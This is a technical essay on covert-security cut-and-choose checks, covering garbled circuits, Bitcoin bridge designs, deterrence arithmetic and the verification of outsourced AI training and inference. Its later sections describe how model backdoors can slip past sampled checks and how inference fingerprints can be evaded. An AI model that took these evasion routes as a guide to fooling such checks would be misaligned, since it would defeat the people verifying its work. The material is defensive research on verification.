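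### What covert security still offers

A covert protocol that leaves one copy unopened and hashes the rest sends about 256 bits per gate with half-gates, 45 fewer than authenticated garbling. With the three-halves scheme, it sends 104 fewer. This saving hardly depends on ε, but the amount of garbling does. Reaching ε = 0.99 takes 199 garblings, while authenticated garbling reaches 1 − 2⁻⁴⁰ with one circuit. If bandwidth is the bottleneck, near-certain detection may add no more time than the 20–40% measured for a check that misses half of all cheats.

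Efficiency is now a reason to choose covert two-party garbling only at low values of ε, but there are other reasons to choose it. Some covert protocols let the evaluator prove to outsiders that the garbler cheated. A failed tag is not such proof, because an evaluator that knows K and Δ can make up a matching or mismatching tag for any bit. De Viti and colleagues note that in most secure-computation protocols an adversary can force one abort after another. Public evidence of cheating lets the victim impose a lasting penalty for the first attempt. Covert protocols can also be simpler, and can avoid the newer assumptions behind compressed preprocessing.

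### Cut-and-choose on Bitcoin

Several teams are now applying cut-and-choose to bridges, which lock bitcoins on the Bitcoin blockchain and represent them on another system. To release the coins, someone has to show on the Bitcoin blockchain what happened on the other system. A short cryptographic proof called a SNARK can do this, but Bitcoin's scripting language is too limited to check one directly. BitVM2, an earlier design, splits the check into steps that the parties can dispute on the blockchain. *BitVM3* (Woll, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) puts BitVM2's worst-case fees at about $16,000, compared with about $9 for the replacement it proposes.

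BitVM3 moves the check into a garbled circuit. The prover, who claims the coins, garbles a circuit that verifies SNARKs and gives it to a challenger in advance. Later the prover posts its proof on Bitcoin with the matching input labels. The challenger runs the circuit, which outputs a secret only if the proof is invalid, and publishing that secret blocks the claim. A dishonest prover would want a circuit that never outputs the secret, so the challenger has to check the garbling before any coins depend on it.

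*BABE* (Garg, Kolonelos and colleagues, 2026) describes a garbled verifier for the widely used Groth16 proofs that has about 10 billion gates, 3 billion of which need encryption. It takes up 42 GiB, and garbling it takes six minutes on one processor core. The paper calls a zero-knowledge proof of correct garbling infeasible at this size and says that cut-and-choose raises the setup time to hours. BitVM's *Garbled SNARK Verifier Circuit* reports garbling 16 copies on eight cores in just under 12 minutes.

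Authenticated garbling fits this setting poorly, which may be why these designs don't use it. In its check, the parties exchange messages after the inputs are known. Here the input arrives through a Bitcoin transaction, perhaps long after setup, and a dishonest prover has no reason to reply. Cut-and-choose becomes easier, because the challenger has no private input and can report a bad copy without leaking anything. If the secret from any one good copy is enough to block the claim, a cheating prover has to spoil every copy that stays closed and no others.

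Under that rule, the formulas for ordinary garbled circuits give this trade-off for an escape probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. The times assume eight cores and 5 minutes 50 seconds per copy, which is the developers' figure.

| Copies garbled | Copies left closed | Storage for closed copies | Time to garble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 22 | 924 GiB | 35 minutes |
| 181 | 7 | 294 GiB | 2 hours 14 minutes |

Each closed copy also has its own input labels, and posting them all on Bitcoin would multiply the fees. *Mosaic* (Khambhati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) solves this by making the labels for the N copies points on a polynomial of degree t. The challenger opens t copies and learns t points, one too few to determine the polynomial. When the prover posts its proof, its signature reveals the missing point, and the challenger computes the labels for every closed copy. The amount of data on the blockchain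 therefore no longer depends on the number of copies. Huang, Katz and Evans used the same threshold technique for output labels in 2013. BitVM's *Garbled SNARK Verifier* includes a version of the polynomial method, and a second method in which the prover posts the labels for one copy and proves how the other copies' labels differ from them.

Attempts to avoid cut-and-choose have had mixed results. In the first BitVM3 design, announced in *Garbled circuits and BitVM3*, the challenger would inspect the circuit in the clear before the garbler disguised it again. Alpen Labs' *A Note on BitVM3 RSA Garbling* then reported that the scheme was probably broken for any circuit in which one gate feeds several others. According to the newsletter 0xResearch, Robin Linus, who works on BitVM3, told other developers that cut-and-choose takes more communication and storage but is simple and rests on very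 conservative assumptions. He was describing the approach of Citrea, whose planned bridge was still at the research stage when the company published *R&D for Clementine v2*.

A smaller circuit makes the extra copies practical. Garg and colleagues replace most of the SNARK verifier with a different kind of encryption and garble only one multiplication on an elliptic curve. With an honest setup, this reduces storage from about 40 GiB to 22.2 MiB and setup time from almost six minutes to 0.17 seconds. The parties still have to guard against a dishonest setup, and Garg and colleagues evaluate cut-and-choose as one way to do this. At 22.2 MiB each, even 44 complete copies would take less than 1 GiB.

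## How high should the detection probability be?

Near-certain detection now adds little to the traffic of a large two-party computation, so a check that uses less traffic is worth considering only if a low detection probability ε is enough. Whether it is enough depends on what the other party could gain by cheating, what it would lose if caught, and how much harm an undetected cheat would do.

### What it takes to deter a cheater

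Suppose a garbler gains G from a successful cheat and loses P if the evaluator catches it, both compared with what it would get by playing honestly. P might be a fine, a lost customer or a damaged reputation. If the evaluator catches an attempt with probability ε and the attempt otherwise succeeds, cheating is worth (1 − ε)G − εP on average. This is zero or less when

ε ≥ G/(G + P).

*Calling out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) gives an equivalent condition in terms of the cheater's utility from honest play, a successful cheat and a failed one.

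If the evaluator opens all but one of t copies, the condition becomes t ≥ 1 + G/P. With G = 9 and P = 1, ε has to be at least 0.9, which takes ten copies. On average, the garbler gains 9 in one attempt out of ten and loses 1 in each of the other nine, so it breaks even. With an eleventh copy, it loses money on average by cheating. In Lindell's protocol, where one good closed copy is enough, the condition is s ≥ 1 + log₂(1 + G/P), or five copies in this example. When G is much larger than P, doubling G doubles the number of copies under the first rule and adds about one under Lindell's.

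Cheating only occasionally doesn't help the garbler, because each attempt has the same expected value. Cheating in every run until caught doesn't help either. The garbler can then expect (1 − ε)/ε successes before it pays P once, which gives the same threshold.

The condition also holds for Lindell's protocol, because cheats that fail without being reported bring the garbler neither a gain nor a penalty. A garbler that spoils one of eight copies faces 127 accusations for every success, so it breaks even when P is G/127. The formula gives the same value for ε = 1 − 1/128.

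The calculation fails if a cheater can hide its unsuccessful attempts. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) applies the same inequality to audits of private datasets. The data holder commits to every item, then must reveal the ones selected by a public random number. If the sample exposes a cheat with probability 0.1, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain, and at 0.05 it must be at least nineteen times.

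But a data holder could secretly register five versions of the commitment and publish only the one whose sample looks best. The audit would then catch the holder only if all five samples exposed the cheating, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain. Karamuk and colleagues' protocol therefore requires the holder to register with several independent servers, under a name that the auditor fixed beforehand. The auditor can then ask the servers about abandoned attempts. For the same purpose, Aumann and Lindell's protocol treats a garbler who stops responding as having cheated.

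### When a caught cheater keeps the gain

So far, a cheater that the evaluator catches gains nothing. If it keeps G anyway, it loses P with probability ε but gains G every time. Cheating then doesn't pay only if

ε ≥ G/P.

If P is smaller than G, no ε is high enough to deter cheating. With G = 9 and P = 1, a cheater makes a net gain of 8 even if the evaluator catches it every time.

Aumann and Lindell compare this to letting a bank robber keep the money after an arrest. G/P is therefore the safer threshold for protocols that meet only the two weaker versions of their definition, and G/(G + P) is right for protocols that meet the strongest.

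The table gives the smallest penalty that makes cheating unprofitable in each case.

| ε | Penalty if a caught cheater gains nothing | Penalty if a caught cheater keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9G | 10G |
| 0.5 | G | 2G |
| 0.9 | 0.11G | 1.11G |
| 0.99 | 0.01G | 1.01G |

The two penalties always differ by G, because the penalty for a cheater that keeps its gain when caught must also cancel that gain. The difference hardly matters at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.9 it makes the required penalty ten times as large. If a caught cheater keeps its gain, a penalty smaller than G can't deter cheating, however likely detection is.

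*ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), which proposes a way to expose false reports in supply chains, gives both conditions. Each party puts up a stake, which it loses if another party's records contradict its own. The paper recommends setting the stake as if a caught liar keeps its gain, unless the system can take the gain back. It also recommends larger stakes for parties who cover for one another, because they lower the probability of detection.

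### When the other party would cheat anyway

If no penalty would deter the other party, the evaluator can use ε only to limit its own losses. The following simple model is an illustration, not a published result, and assumes that check copies and evaluation copies cost the same. Let c be the cost of one copy and L the evaluator's loss from an undetected cheat.

If the evaluator opens all but one of t copies, the copies and the expected loss together come to

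ct + L/t.

This is lowest at t = √(L/c), where the evaluator spends as much on copies as it still expects to lose. With Lindell's protocol, the total is

cs + L·2^(−s+1),

which is lowest at s = 1 + log₂(L·ln 2/c). The table rounds s to the better whole number.

| L/c | Copies, opening all but one | Total | Copies, one good closed copy enough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20c | 7 | 8.6c |
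| 10,000 | 100 | 200c | 14 | 15.2c |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,000c | 20 | 21.9c |

A hundredfold increase in the possible loss makes the first approach ten times as expensive, but adds only six or seven copies to the second. The totals for Lindell's protocol are slightly too high because they use 1 − ε as the probability of a loss. A single attempt to cheat succeeds only about half that often, so one fewer copy would be enough. Under either rule, an evaluator whose possible loss L is less than 2c shouldn't check, because a second copy costs c and saves at most half of L.

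An evaluator rarely knows whether the other party would cheat regardless of the penalty. If it assigns this a probability q, it can replace L with qL. Suppose q is 1%, L/c is 10,000, and everyone else has G = 9 and P = 1. Eleven copies then deter everyone who cares about the penalty, and the remaining 1% cause an expected loss of about 9c. Including 11c for the copies, the total is about 20c, a tenth of the cost of preparing for someone certain to cheat.

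Deterrence can also be too expensive. If G/P is 999, deterring the garbler by opening all but one copy takes 1,000 copies, which cost 1,000c. If L/c is 10,000, the evaluator would do better to use 100 copies and accept that the garbler will cheat. The expected total is then 200c, made up of 100c for the copies and 100c in expected losses from cheating.

Check copies and evaluation copies rarely cost the same, and this can reverse the ranking. Suppose the parties compute AES, bandwidth is their only cost, and L is 10,000 times the cost of sending one full circuit. A check copy uses 1/4,533 of the bandwidth of an evaluation copy. Opening all but one copy works best with about 6,700 copies, and the bandwidth and expected loss together cost as much as sending four full circuits. The total for Lindell's protocol with half its copies closed is about eight circuits, even without counting its second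 computation. Few parties would want to garble 6,700 circuits, though. Authenticated garbling would use about 1.2 circuits' worth of bandwidth, not counting setup, and leave almost no expected loss.

If authenticated garbling is available, then, cut-and-choose has little advantage against a party that will cheat despite the risk of being caught. Covert protocols are most useful when the penalty for being caught is at least as large as the gain from cheating. A detection probability ε of 1/2 is then enough to deter cheating, provided a caught cheater gains nothing. Two copies achieve this and take 20–40% more time than running without a check.

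### Raising the penalty

Asharov and Orlandi argue that the detection probability ε can be much lower if the victim can prove the fraud to others. In an ordinary covert protocol, a victim who catches the other party cheating can't convince anyone else, because the victim could have made up the whole record of messages. The cheater's reputation therefore suffers only with the victim. They give the example of a powerful company that cheats a private citizen. Without evidence, the citizen can't sue or persuade anyone, so the company may have little to fear even if the citizen is likely to notice.

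Some protocols give the victim a certificate of the cheating that anyone can check. If the publicity raises the penalty for being caught, P, from 1 to 9 while the gain from undetected cheating, G, stays at 9, the required detection probability ε falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the number of copies falls from ten to two.

Having both parties sign every message isn't enough to produce such a certificate, because a garbler that sees it is about to be exposed could stop before signing the incriminating message. The certificate could also reveal the victim's private input, since the victim's record of the run depends on that input.

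Asharov and Orlandi solve the first problem with signed oblivious transfer. The garbler supplies the answers to every possible check in advance, and the evaluator receives the one it chose together with the garbler's signature. The garbler doesn't learn which check the evaluator chose, so it has to decide whether to stop before it knows whether the check will expose its fraud. The signature covers the evaluator's choice as well as the answer. Otherwise the garbler could supply the same valid answer for every check, and the signed record would look correct even when the answer belonged to a different check. For the second problem, they require that the certificate reveal nothing about the victim's input and that nobody can produce one against an honest party.

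They describe the protocol as almost as efficient as Aumann and Lindell's. They believe, but don't test, that public exposure would hurt a cheater far more than private discovery. This is plausible for a company with customers to lose, but much less so for an anonymous online account.

A cheater that can create a new identity loses nothing when its old one is disgraced. In *Financially Backed Covert Security*, Faust, Hazay and colleagues therefore have every party pay a deposit before the protocol starts. A program on a blockchain acts as judge and destroys a cheater's deposit. Each instruction the program runs incurs a fee, and judges in earlier protocols had to recompute an entire run. The judge in this paper recomputes only one message, or one gate if the parties first narrow down where they disagree.

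A deposit also makes P a known amount. If the evaluator opens all but one of t copies and a caught cheater gains nothing, the deposit has to be at least G/(t − 1), which is G with two copies and G/10 with eleven. The parties can therefore either garble more circuits or tie up more money, and honest parties have to tie up money too.

Schwartzbach (2021), in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, adds a safety margin. He assumes that the parties care only about their average gain and that every outcome has a price, but he notes that someone might still cheat out of spite or for revenge. He therefore wants cheating to lose at least some amount m, instead of merely breaking even. In the notation used here, the deposit becomes

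P ≥ ((1 − ε)G + m)/ε.

With G = 9 and ε = 0.5, a margin of 3 raises the deposit from 9 to 15. Schwartzbach proves that in any scheme that doesn't pay out more than it takes in, the largest penalty must grow at least in proportion to the margin.

### Reducing what a cheat can gain

Lowering G has the same effect on the required ε as raising P by the same factor. Mohassel and Riva (2013), in *Garbled Circuits Checking Garbled Circuits*, call ordinary covert security all-or-nothing because an undetected cheat can compromise both the honest party's input and the result. They propose a stronger guarantee, under which the honest party never accepts a wrong result and an undetected cheat reveals at most one bit of the honest party's input.

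Each party garbles circuits for the other, and they compare the results before either accepts a result, as in the later protocol by Liu and colleagues. Mohassel and Riva show that opening all but one of each party's circuits isn't enough to make this comparison safe. A cheater could garble every circuit correctly but enter different inputs in the two unopened ones, and would learn from the comparison whether the outputs match. This attack would leak information every time, not just with probability 1/t.

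To prevent this, they add small circuits that XOR each party's input with a random string. The parties can compare these disguised inputs without revealing the real ones. The final result stays masked until the comparison is over, so a party that fails it doesn't learn the result.

In the simpler of the two protocols, each party garbles 1/δ circuits, where δ is the probability that a cheat escapes detection. For δ = 2⁻¹⁰, that is about a thousand circuits each. In the other protocol, the number of circuits grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Each protocol takes roughly as much work as running a comparable covert protocol once in each direction.

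If the one-bit limit lowers G from 9 to 1 and P is 1, each party needs two circuits, for a total of four instead of the ten in the earlier example. The evaluator also has less to lose. If L/c is 10,000 for a full breach and a one-bit leak does 1% as much damage, the total is lowest with seven circuits per party, at about 28c instead of 200c.

However, the cheater chooses which bit to learn, and it can be the answer to any yes-or-no question about the other party's input. For the two firms that may want to merge, the entire input is one bit, so limiting the leak to one bit doesn't protect it. In an auction, a bidder might learn whether a rival's bid is above ten million. One bit from a large medical database will usually be worth far less than the whole database. Repeating the attack is risky even when the cheater escapes the circuit checks, because one of the two answers makes the run fail,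 which the victim can see.

### Choosing ε without knowing the gain or the penalty

Aumann and Lindell intended users to adjust ε to their circumstances, because they expected even a covert adversary to weigh the risk of being caught against the benefits of cheating. In *Honorific Security* (2025), Dai, Jiang and colleagues still called it an open question how to set ε properly before a protocol runs.

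Using the inequality requires numbers that neither party fully knows. G depends partly on the evaluator's input, which the protocol is supposed to hide from the garbler. P depends on the garbler's finances, other customers and plans, which the evaluator can only guess at. A garbler about to close its business has little reputation left to protect, even if it had much more to lose a year earlier.

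A wrong estimate of G or P matters more in some designs than in others. Suppose the evaluator plans for G = 9 and P = 1, but the real gain is 90. If the evaluator opens nine of ten copies, the garbler makes an average profit of 8.1 per attempt, and deterring the garbler would take 91 copies. With Lindell's protocol, the evaluator would need eight copies instead of five. The less the evaluator knows about G and P, the stronger the case for a design in which detection improves exponentially, or for authenticated garbling.

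Averages are also a poor guide to a loss that happens once and can't be undone. An evaluator that runs thousands of small computations can treat an occasional leak as a business expense, but a company with one trade secret can't, and neither can a patient whose genome leaks. At ε = 0.9, one attempt to cheat in ten still succeeds. If the evaluator can't put a limit on the loss L, √(L/c) has no limit either, and only near-certain detection makes sense.

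Some parties don't mind being caught. An intelligence service may accept exposure if the information is valuable enough. An employee or intruder who controls a firm's computers may take the gain and leave the firm to pay the penalty. If the intruder also has the firm's signing key, the certificate will name the firm. Public proof and larger deposits therefore do little to deter such an employee or intruder.

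Dai and colleagues avoid choosing an ε below 1 by moving the check to after the computation. The two parties exchange signed and encrypted evidence during the computation, and either can later ask an outside arbiter to examine it. The arbiter identifies a cheater with overwhelming probability. They report that their protocol, including arbitration, runs up to 2.37 times as fast as the best covert protocol and 13.3 times as fast as the best malicious one.

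In their model, however, the cheater obtains the other party's input before the arbiter gets involved, and keeps what it learned. The penalty must therefore be at least as large as the gain, even though detection is almost certain. It must be larger still if the victim doesn't always ask for arbitration. If the victim asks in only half of its runs, ε falls back to 1/2 and the penalty must be at least twice the gain.

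## Does the same arithmetic hold for AI computation?

A company that pays someone else to train an AI model, or that buys a model's answers from a provider, is in much the same position as an evaluator with a garbled circuit. It receives a result that doesn't show whether the other party did the agreed work. It can check by re-execution, which means running some of the work again and comparing the results. How likely this is to catch a cheat depends on how far AI computation meets the four conditions behind the formula 1 − 1/t:

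- The copies are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which one stays closed.
- The garbler commits to every copy before the evaluator makes a random choice.
- Opening a copy reveals nothing private.
- The check is exact. Good copies always pass and bad ones always fail.

### Committing to a training run

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over many steps. In each step, the trainer runs a batch of data through the model and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeated training runs aren't interchangeable, because different random starting weights lead to different, equally valid models (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026, *SciCheck*). Proposals for checking training therefore divide a single run into segments and re-run some of them.

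Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, had the trainer log checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, and the batches used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps that follow, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a log would take at least as much work as training. To save effort, their verifier could start with the segments between checkpoints where the weights changed most, but a forger who knows that rule can keep the changes in its false segments small. According to Nguyen and colleagues, later research found ways to forge logs that pass the check with less work than honest training.

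In SciCheck, the trainer has to commit to its log before it learns which parts the verifier will examine:

1. The trainer publishes the dataset, the model's design and the training settings.
2. It divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment it saves the starting weights, the rest of the training program's state, the order of the batches and the final weights.
3. After each pass through the data, it hashes these records into a Merkle tree and posts the top hash on a public ledger. That one short hash commits the trainer to all the records, and the trainer can later open any of them separately.
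4. A random value that didn't exist when the trainer posted the hash, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, selects the segments to check.
5. The trainer reveals those segments. The verifier confirms that they match the posted hash, re-runs the 50 steps, and measures how far its result is from the final weights that the trainer committed to.

The trainer can still exploit the timing of the selections. If the ledger selects a fixed total of k segments, a few after each pass, the trainer knows once all k have been selected that nobody will check the rest, and can fabricate it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that earlier selections give the trainer no information about later ones. They haven't built the ledger yet.

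A trainer could also commit to honest segments from one run and hand over a model from another. To prevent this, the verifier can check that the hash of each segment's final weights matches the hash of the next segment's starting weights, and that the last segment's final hash matches the hash of the delivered model. The verifier can do this for every segment because it doesn't require rerunning any training.

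The commitment should cover the trainer's random choices too. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, gave a way for the trainer to commit in advance to the random seed used in training, which leaves it less freedom to construct a forgery. They also used the fact that a model temporarily fits data unusually well just after training on it, which lets a verifier test whether the model was trained on a particular example. They reported that their checks caught every attack on Proof-of-Learning known at the time.

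### The probability of drawing a false segment

Suppose a run has N segments, b of them are false, and the verifier re-runs k at random. If the verifier recognises every false segment it re-runs, the escape probability is

C(N − b, k) / C(N, k),

which is roughly (1 − b/N)^k when k is much smaller than N. With b = 1 and k = N − 1, it is 1/N, as it is for garbled circuits.

The formula is the same, but a false segment has a different effect. An evaluator of garbled circuits needs only the closed copy to be good, but a buyer of a trained model uses all the segments, and each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. One false segment can therefore change the finished model even if the trainer computes every later segment honestly, and re-running those later segments won't reveal the problem.

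For a run with 1,000 segments, the verifier has to re-run this many:

| False segments | Re-runs for ε = 0.9 | Re-runs for ε = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 990 |
| 10 | 205 | 368 |
| 100 | 22 | 43 |
| 500 | 4 | 7 |

If only one of N segments is false, repeating k segments chosen at random catches it with probability k/N, so a 0.9 chance of detection requires repeating 90% of the training. If a tenth of the segments are false, repeating 22 is enough for the same chance.

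Dividing the run into shorter segments reduces the verifier's work against some cheats. If the trainer skipped a continuous tenth of the training, the verifier needs to repeat about 22 segments, whether the run has 1,000 or 10,000. With 10,000 segments, that is only 0.22% of the training instead of 2.2%, although the trainer has to save ten times as many checkpoints. Shorter segments make no difference against a single false step, because the detection probability equals the share of the training that the verifier repeats.

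Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on three kinds of small neural network. Their forger skipped the last 10%, 30% or 50% of the training steps and committed to its last genuine checkpoint in place of the missing ones. The verifier re-ran ten segments. The formula predicts that at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% of these forgeries should pass, respectively. Across the three networks, 31–49%, 2–4% and none passed. The highest figure, 49%, came from an image classifier with 83 segments. The verifier's draws missed every false segment in 47% of that classifier's 45 runs, compared with an exact probability of 30%, so most of the excess was due to chance. To catch at least 95% of trainers that skip 10% of the steps, the verifier would need to check 29 segments.

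### Cheats that need many false segments and cheats that need one

A trainer that cheats to save computing time has to falsify many segments, because the time it saves is proportional to the work it skips. A cheat that works by changing the whole run also has to falsify many segments. Nguyen and colleagues flipped the sign of some weight adjustments in every step, and in other runs corrupted part of the training data. Both changes affected every segment, and none of these runs passed the re-execution check.

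*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a few training examples are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and concludes that checks based on probability could miss it. If those examples fit into one segment, the ten re-runs in the SciCheck experiments would have had only a 1.5–12% chance of catching the trainer, depending on the length of the run. At 1.5%, deterring the trainer would take a penalty about 66 times its gain from cheating, even if it also lost that gain when caught.

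Donaghy and colleagues therefore want people to check every step. They trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, and published its training data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth. Volunteers can each replay a few steps on their own computers, so together they cover the whole run. But they need to coordinate. If a run had 1,000 segments and volunteers picked them at random, any particular segment would have a 90% chance of being checked only after about 2,300 checks, compared with 900 if the volunteers divided the segments up.

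Even a complete audit proves only that the published data and procedure produced the model. If the data contains examples that plant a backdoor, every step will still pass, though an auditor can search the data for those examples.

### Why an honest re-run can give a different result

Computers round almost every result when they calculate with fractions, so the order of a sum can change the answer. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each result is rounded down to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware and the workload. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with the same software, produced 80 different outputs,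 even though the model always output the word fragment with the highest computed probability.

A verifier that re-runs a segment therefore has to accept any result within some tolerance. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), this tolerance should be larger than the differences between honest repeats of a segment, but far smaller than the distance between the final weights of separate training runs.

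When the check allows a tolerance, more than one result can pass. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a log as valid if every step in it lands within the tolerance of the recomputed step. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that several different checkpoints can meet that requirement for the same step. A log that passes is therefore a plausible account of the training, but not necessarily an accurate one.

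In the SciCheck results for the image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance that the weights moved during a segment. One forged run passed even though the verifier drew a partly false segment. The forger had computed 35 of the segment's 50 steps, which put the final weights off by 58% of the distance, and the tolerance for that run was 65%. A trainer that skipped the last 15 steps of every segment might save 30% of the work and still pass, however many segments the verifier drew. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test forgers that adapt to the check in this way.

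Let τ be the probability that the verifier recognises a false segment when it re-runs one. Zhu and colleagues give the exact formula for cut-and-choose with an imperfect check. Applied to training segments, the escape probability is

Σ C(b, i) · C(N − b, k − i) / C(N, k) · (1 − τ)^i,

where the sum runs over i, the number of false segments among the k that the verifier draws, and (1 − τ)^i is the probability that all of them pass. This is roughly (1 − τb/N)^k. With τ = 1/2 and 100 false segments out of 1,000, the verifier needs about 45 re-runs for ε = 0.9 instead of 22. With one false segment, ε is τk/N, so the verifier would miss it half the time even if it repeated the entire training. The trainer also chooses how to cheat, so the τ that matters belongs to the cheat that is hardest to recognise.

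An inexact check can also make the verifier accuse an honest trainer. If each honest segment independently fails its check with probability α, an honest run fails at least one of k checks with probability 1 − (1 − α)^k. At α = 1%, 22 checks would reject 20% of honest runs, and 900 would reject nearly all of them. A check with a high α therefore can't meet the definition of covert security, however often it catches cheats. A looser tolerance lowers α but also lowers τ.

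### Measured error rates

Nguyen and colleagues' complete check, which combines re-execution with a statistical test, rejected 4.4% of the image classifier's honest runs and none of the other two networks' honest runs. Re-execution alone, checking ten segments, rejected about 3% of the classifier's honest runs. If segments fail independently, checking 29 segments would raise that rate to about 8%.

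More evidence comes from inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens. A provider might save money by secretly using a smaller model or by quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits. To check an answer, the verifier runs all the text's tokens through its own copy of the model in one pass and compares the results.

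In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens, based on the 128 largest values in the last layer. The verifier computes the same values and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size. Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38 mismatches. Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28, runs with a secretly altered prompt had at least 67, and runs with the wrong model had at least 125, so the check made no errors in their tests. They warn that the gap between honest and dishonest runs is small when the provider switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

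A provider can also evade the check completely by generating the text with a model that needs less compute, then running the finished text through the right model to make the fingerprints. This takes less work than generating the text with the right model. Against this cheat τ is 0 because, as Karvonen and colleagues explain, fingerprints show only that the right model processed the text, not that it produced it.

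Karvonen and colleagues' own method checks the choice of tokens. A language model scores every possible next token, and common software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise, so the verifier can predict almost every token (more than 98% in the tests). Where their tokens differ, the verifier measures how far the provider's token scored below its own choice, averages this over many tokens, and compares the result with a threshold taken from honest runs. The researchers also tested their own kind of fingerprint, which needs fewer tokens but can't check how the provider chose them.

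| Check | What the other party did | Honest work rejected | Cheats detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, ten segments | Skipped 10% of the training | 0–4.4% | 53–69% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, ten segments | Skipped 30% of the training | 0–4.4% | 96–98% |
| Ong and colleagues | Used another model or altered the prompt | None in tests | All in tests |
| Karvonen and colleagues, tokens | Stored the model in 4 bits | At most 1% | Nearly all, within 300 tokens |
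| Karvonen and colleagues, tokens | Stored the results for earlier tokens in 8 bits | At most 1% | Most, within 1,000–5,000 tokens |
| Karvonen and colleagues, fingerprints | Stored the model in 4 bits | At most 1% | Nearly all, within 2 tokens |

The token check needs so much text because a slightly degraded model usually picks the same tokens as the proper one. The check can expose a provider that cheats on every request, but one short answer contains too little evidence. Detection was also weaker when the two sides used different hardware. In that case, the check did not reliably detect two of the smallest changes to the largest model tested, which has 30 billion weights.

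Someone also has to decide which differences to accept from an honest provider. The outputs of one widely used program for running models differed from those of the others about as much as the outputs of a provider that stored earlier results in 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues left the program out of their main set of honest runs because including it would have meant tolerating that cheat. Ong and colleagues note that a customer might also exploit the threshold by searching for prompts that produce unusually large rounding differences and make an honest provider fail.

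The other approach is to remove the noise. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library of standard AI operations that give identical results on different hardware. It adds numbers in a fixed order and standardizes other details that vary between processors, such as how to treat numbers extremely close to zero. Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train Open-1B, and also fixed the order of the training data so that it doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. A volunteer who replays a step on a home computer should get exactly the published hash, so τ is 1 and α is 0. Training this way was about five times slower than with ordinary software.

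The check can therefore be exact only if the trainer plans for it from the start, since it can't be made exact afterwards for a model trained with ordinary software. For inference, Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary, because providers use many types of GPU and write their own software.

### What an opened segment reveals

An opened garbled circuit contains only random labels, so opening it doesn't reveal anyone's input. Where a protocol needs inputs from the start, the parties can sometimes use dummy inputs for the runs they open. In *Efficient Three-party Computation* (Chen, 2019), three parties run a computation several times, and each party supplies both its true input and a random string for every run. A jointly generated selector, which none of them knows in advance, decides which of the two each run uses. The parties open the runs that used random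 strings and take the result from the others. This wouldn't work for training, because the trainer sees the data and could tell a test run from a real one.

Opening a training segment gives the verifier the real weights and data. Near the end of training, those weights are almost the finished model, so one opened segment can reveal most of what the trainer has to sell. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust to manage training data and would use Proof-of-Learning to check that a developer trained only on that data. It acknowledges that commercial concerns may make developers reluctant to hand over their training records and weights.

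The proposed remedies either limit who sees the opened segments or give up secrecy. In the data trust's version, the developer sends encrypted checkpoints. Outsiders can't read them, but the trust needs the actual weights to re-run a segment, so the developer has to trust it with them. SciCheck's verifier receives only the selected segments, and Nguyen and colleagues assume it follows the protocol. Open-1B avoids the problem because everything about it is public. Zero-knowledge proofs could hide the weights and data even from the verifier, but they take far more computation.

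Checking inference reveals less, at least for models whose weights are already public. A customer can run its own copy of the model and check the answers to its own requests, so nobody else learns anything. If the weights are secret, the provider has to trust the verifier with them. That verifier will also see other people's prompts if it checks their requests.

### Inference batches as copies

Batches of inference requests come closest to interchangeable copies. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model trained partly on text it had generated in batches on untrusted computers. Validators check the batches with TOPLOC and can save work by checking only a random sample. The computers' owners don't know which batches the validators will check, so they have a reason to do all of them properly. The validators can reject a bad batch and still use the rest, because no batch depends on another's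 output.

The buyer uses all the batches it doesn't check, so the formula for training segments applies too. A provider that uses a cheaper model for 10% of its batches has about a 10% chance of escaping 22 perfect checks. A provider that alters one batch out of 1,000 escapes the same checks about 98% of the time. An altered batch of ordinary requests usually affects only the customers in that batch, whereas one false training segment can affect everyone who uses the model.

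The random choice of which requests to check also has to come after the provider has answered them. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that customers of openly available models can start checking now, by sending test requests with the randomness turned off and comparing the answers with those from their own copy of the model. They tried this on several providers of an 8-billion-parameter model. But a provider that learns to recognise such requests can answer them with the right model and everything else with a cheaper one. Choosing from ordinary requests after they have been answered avoids this, as long as the provider used a known random seed for each.

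## What do cheap and near-sound checks of AI computation cost?

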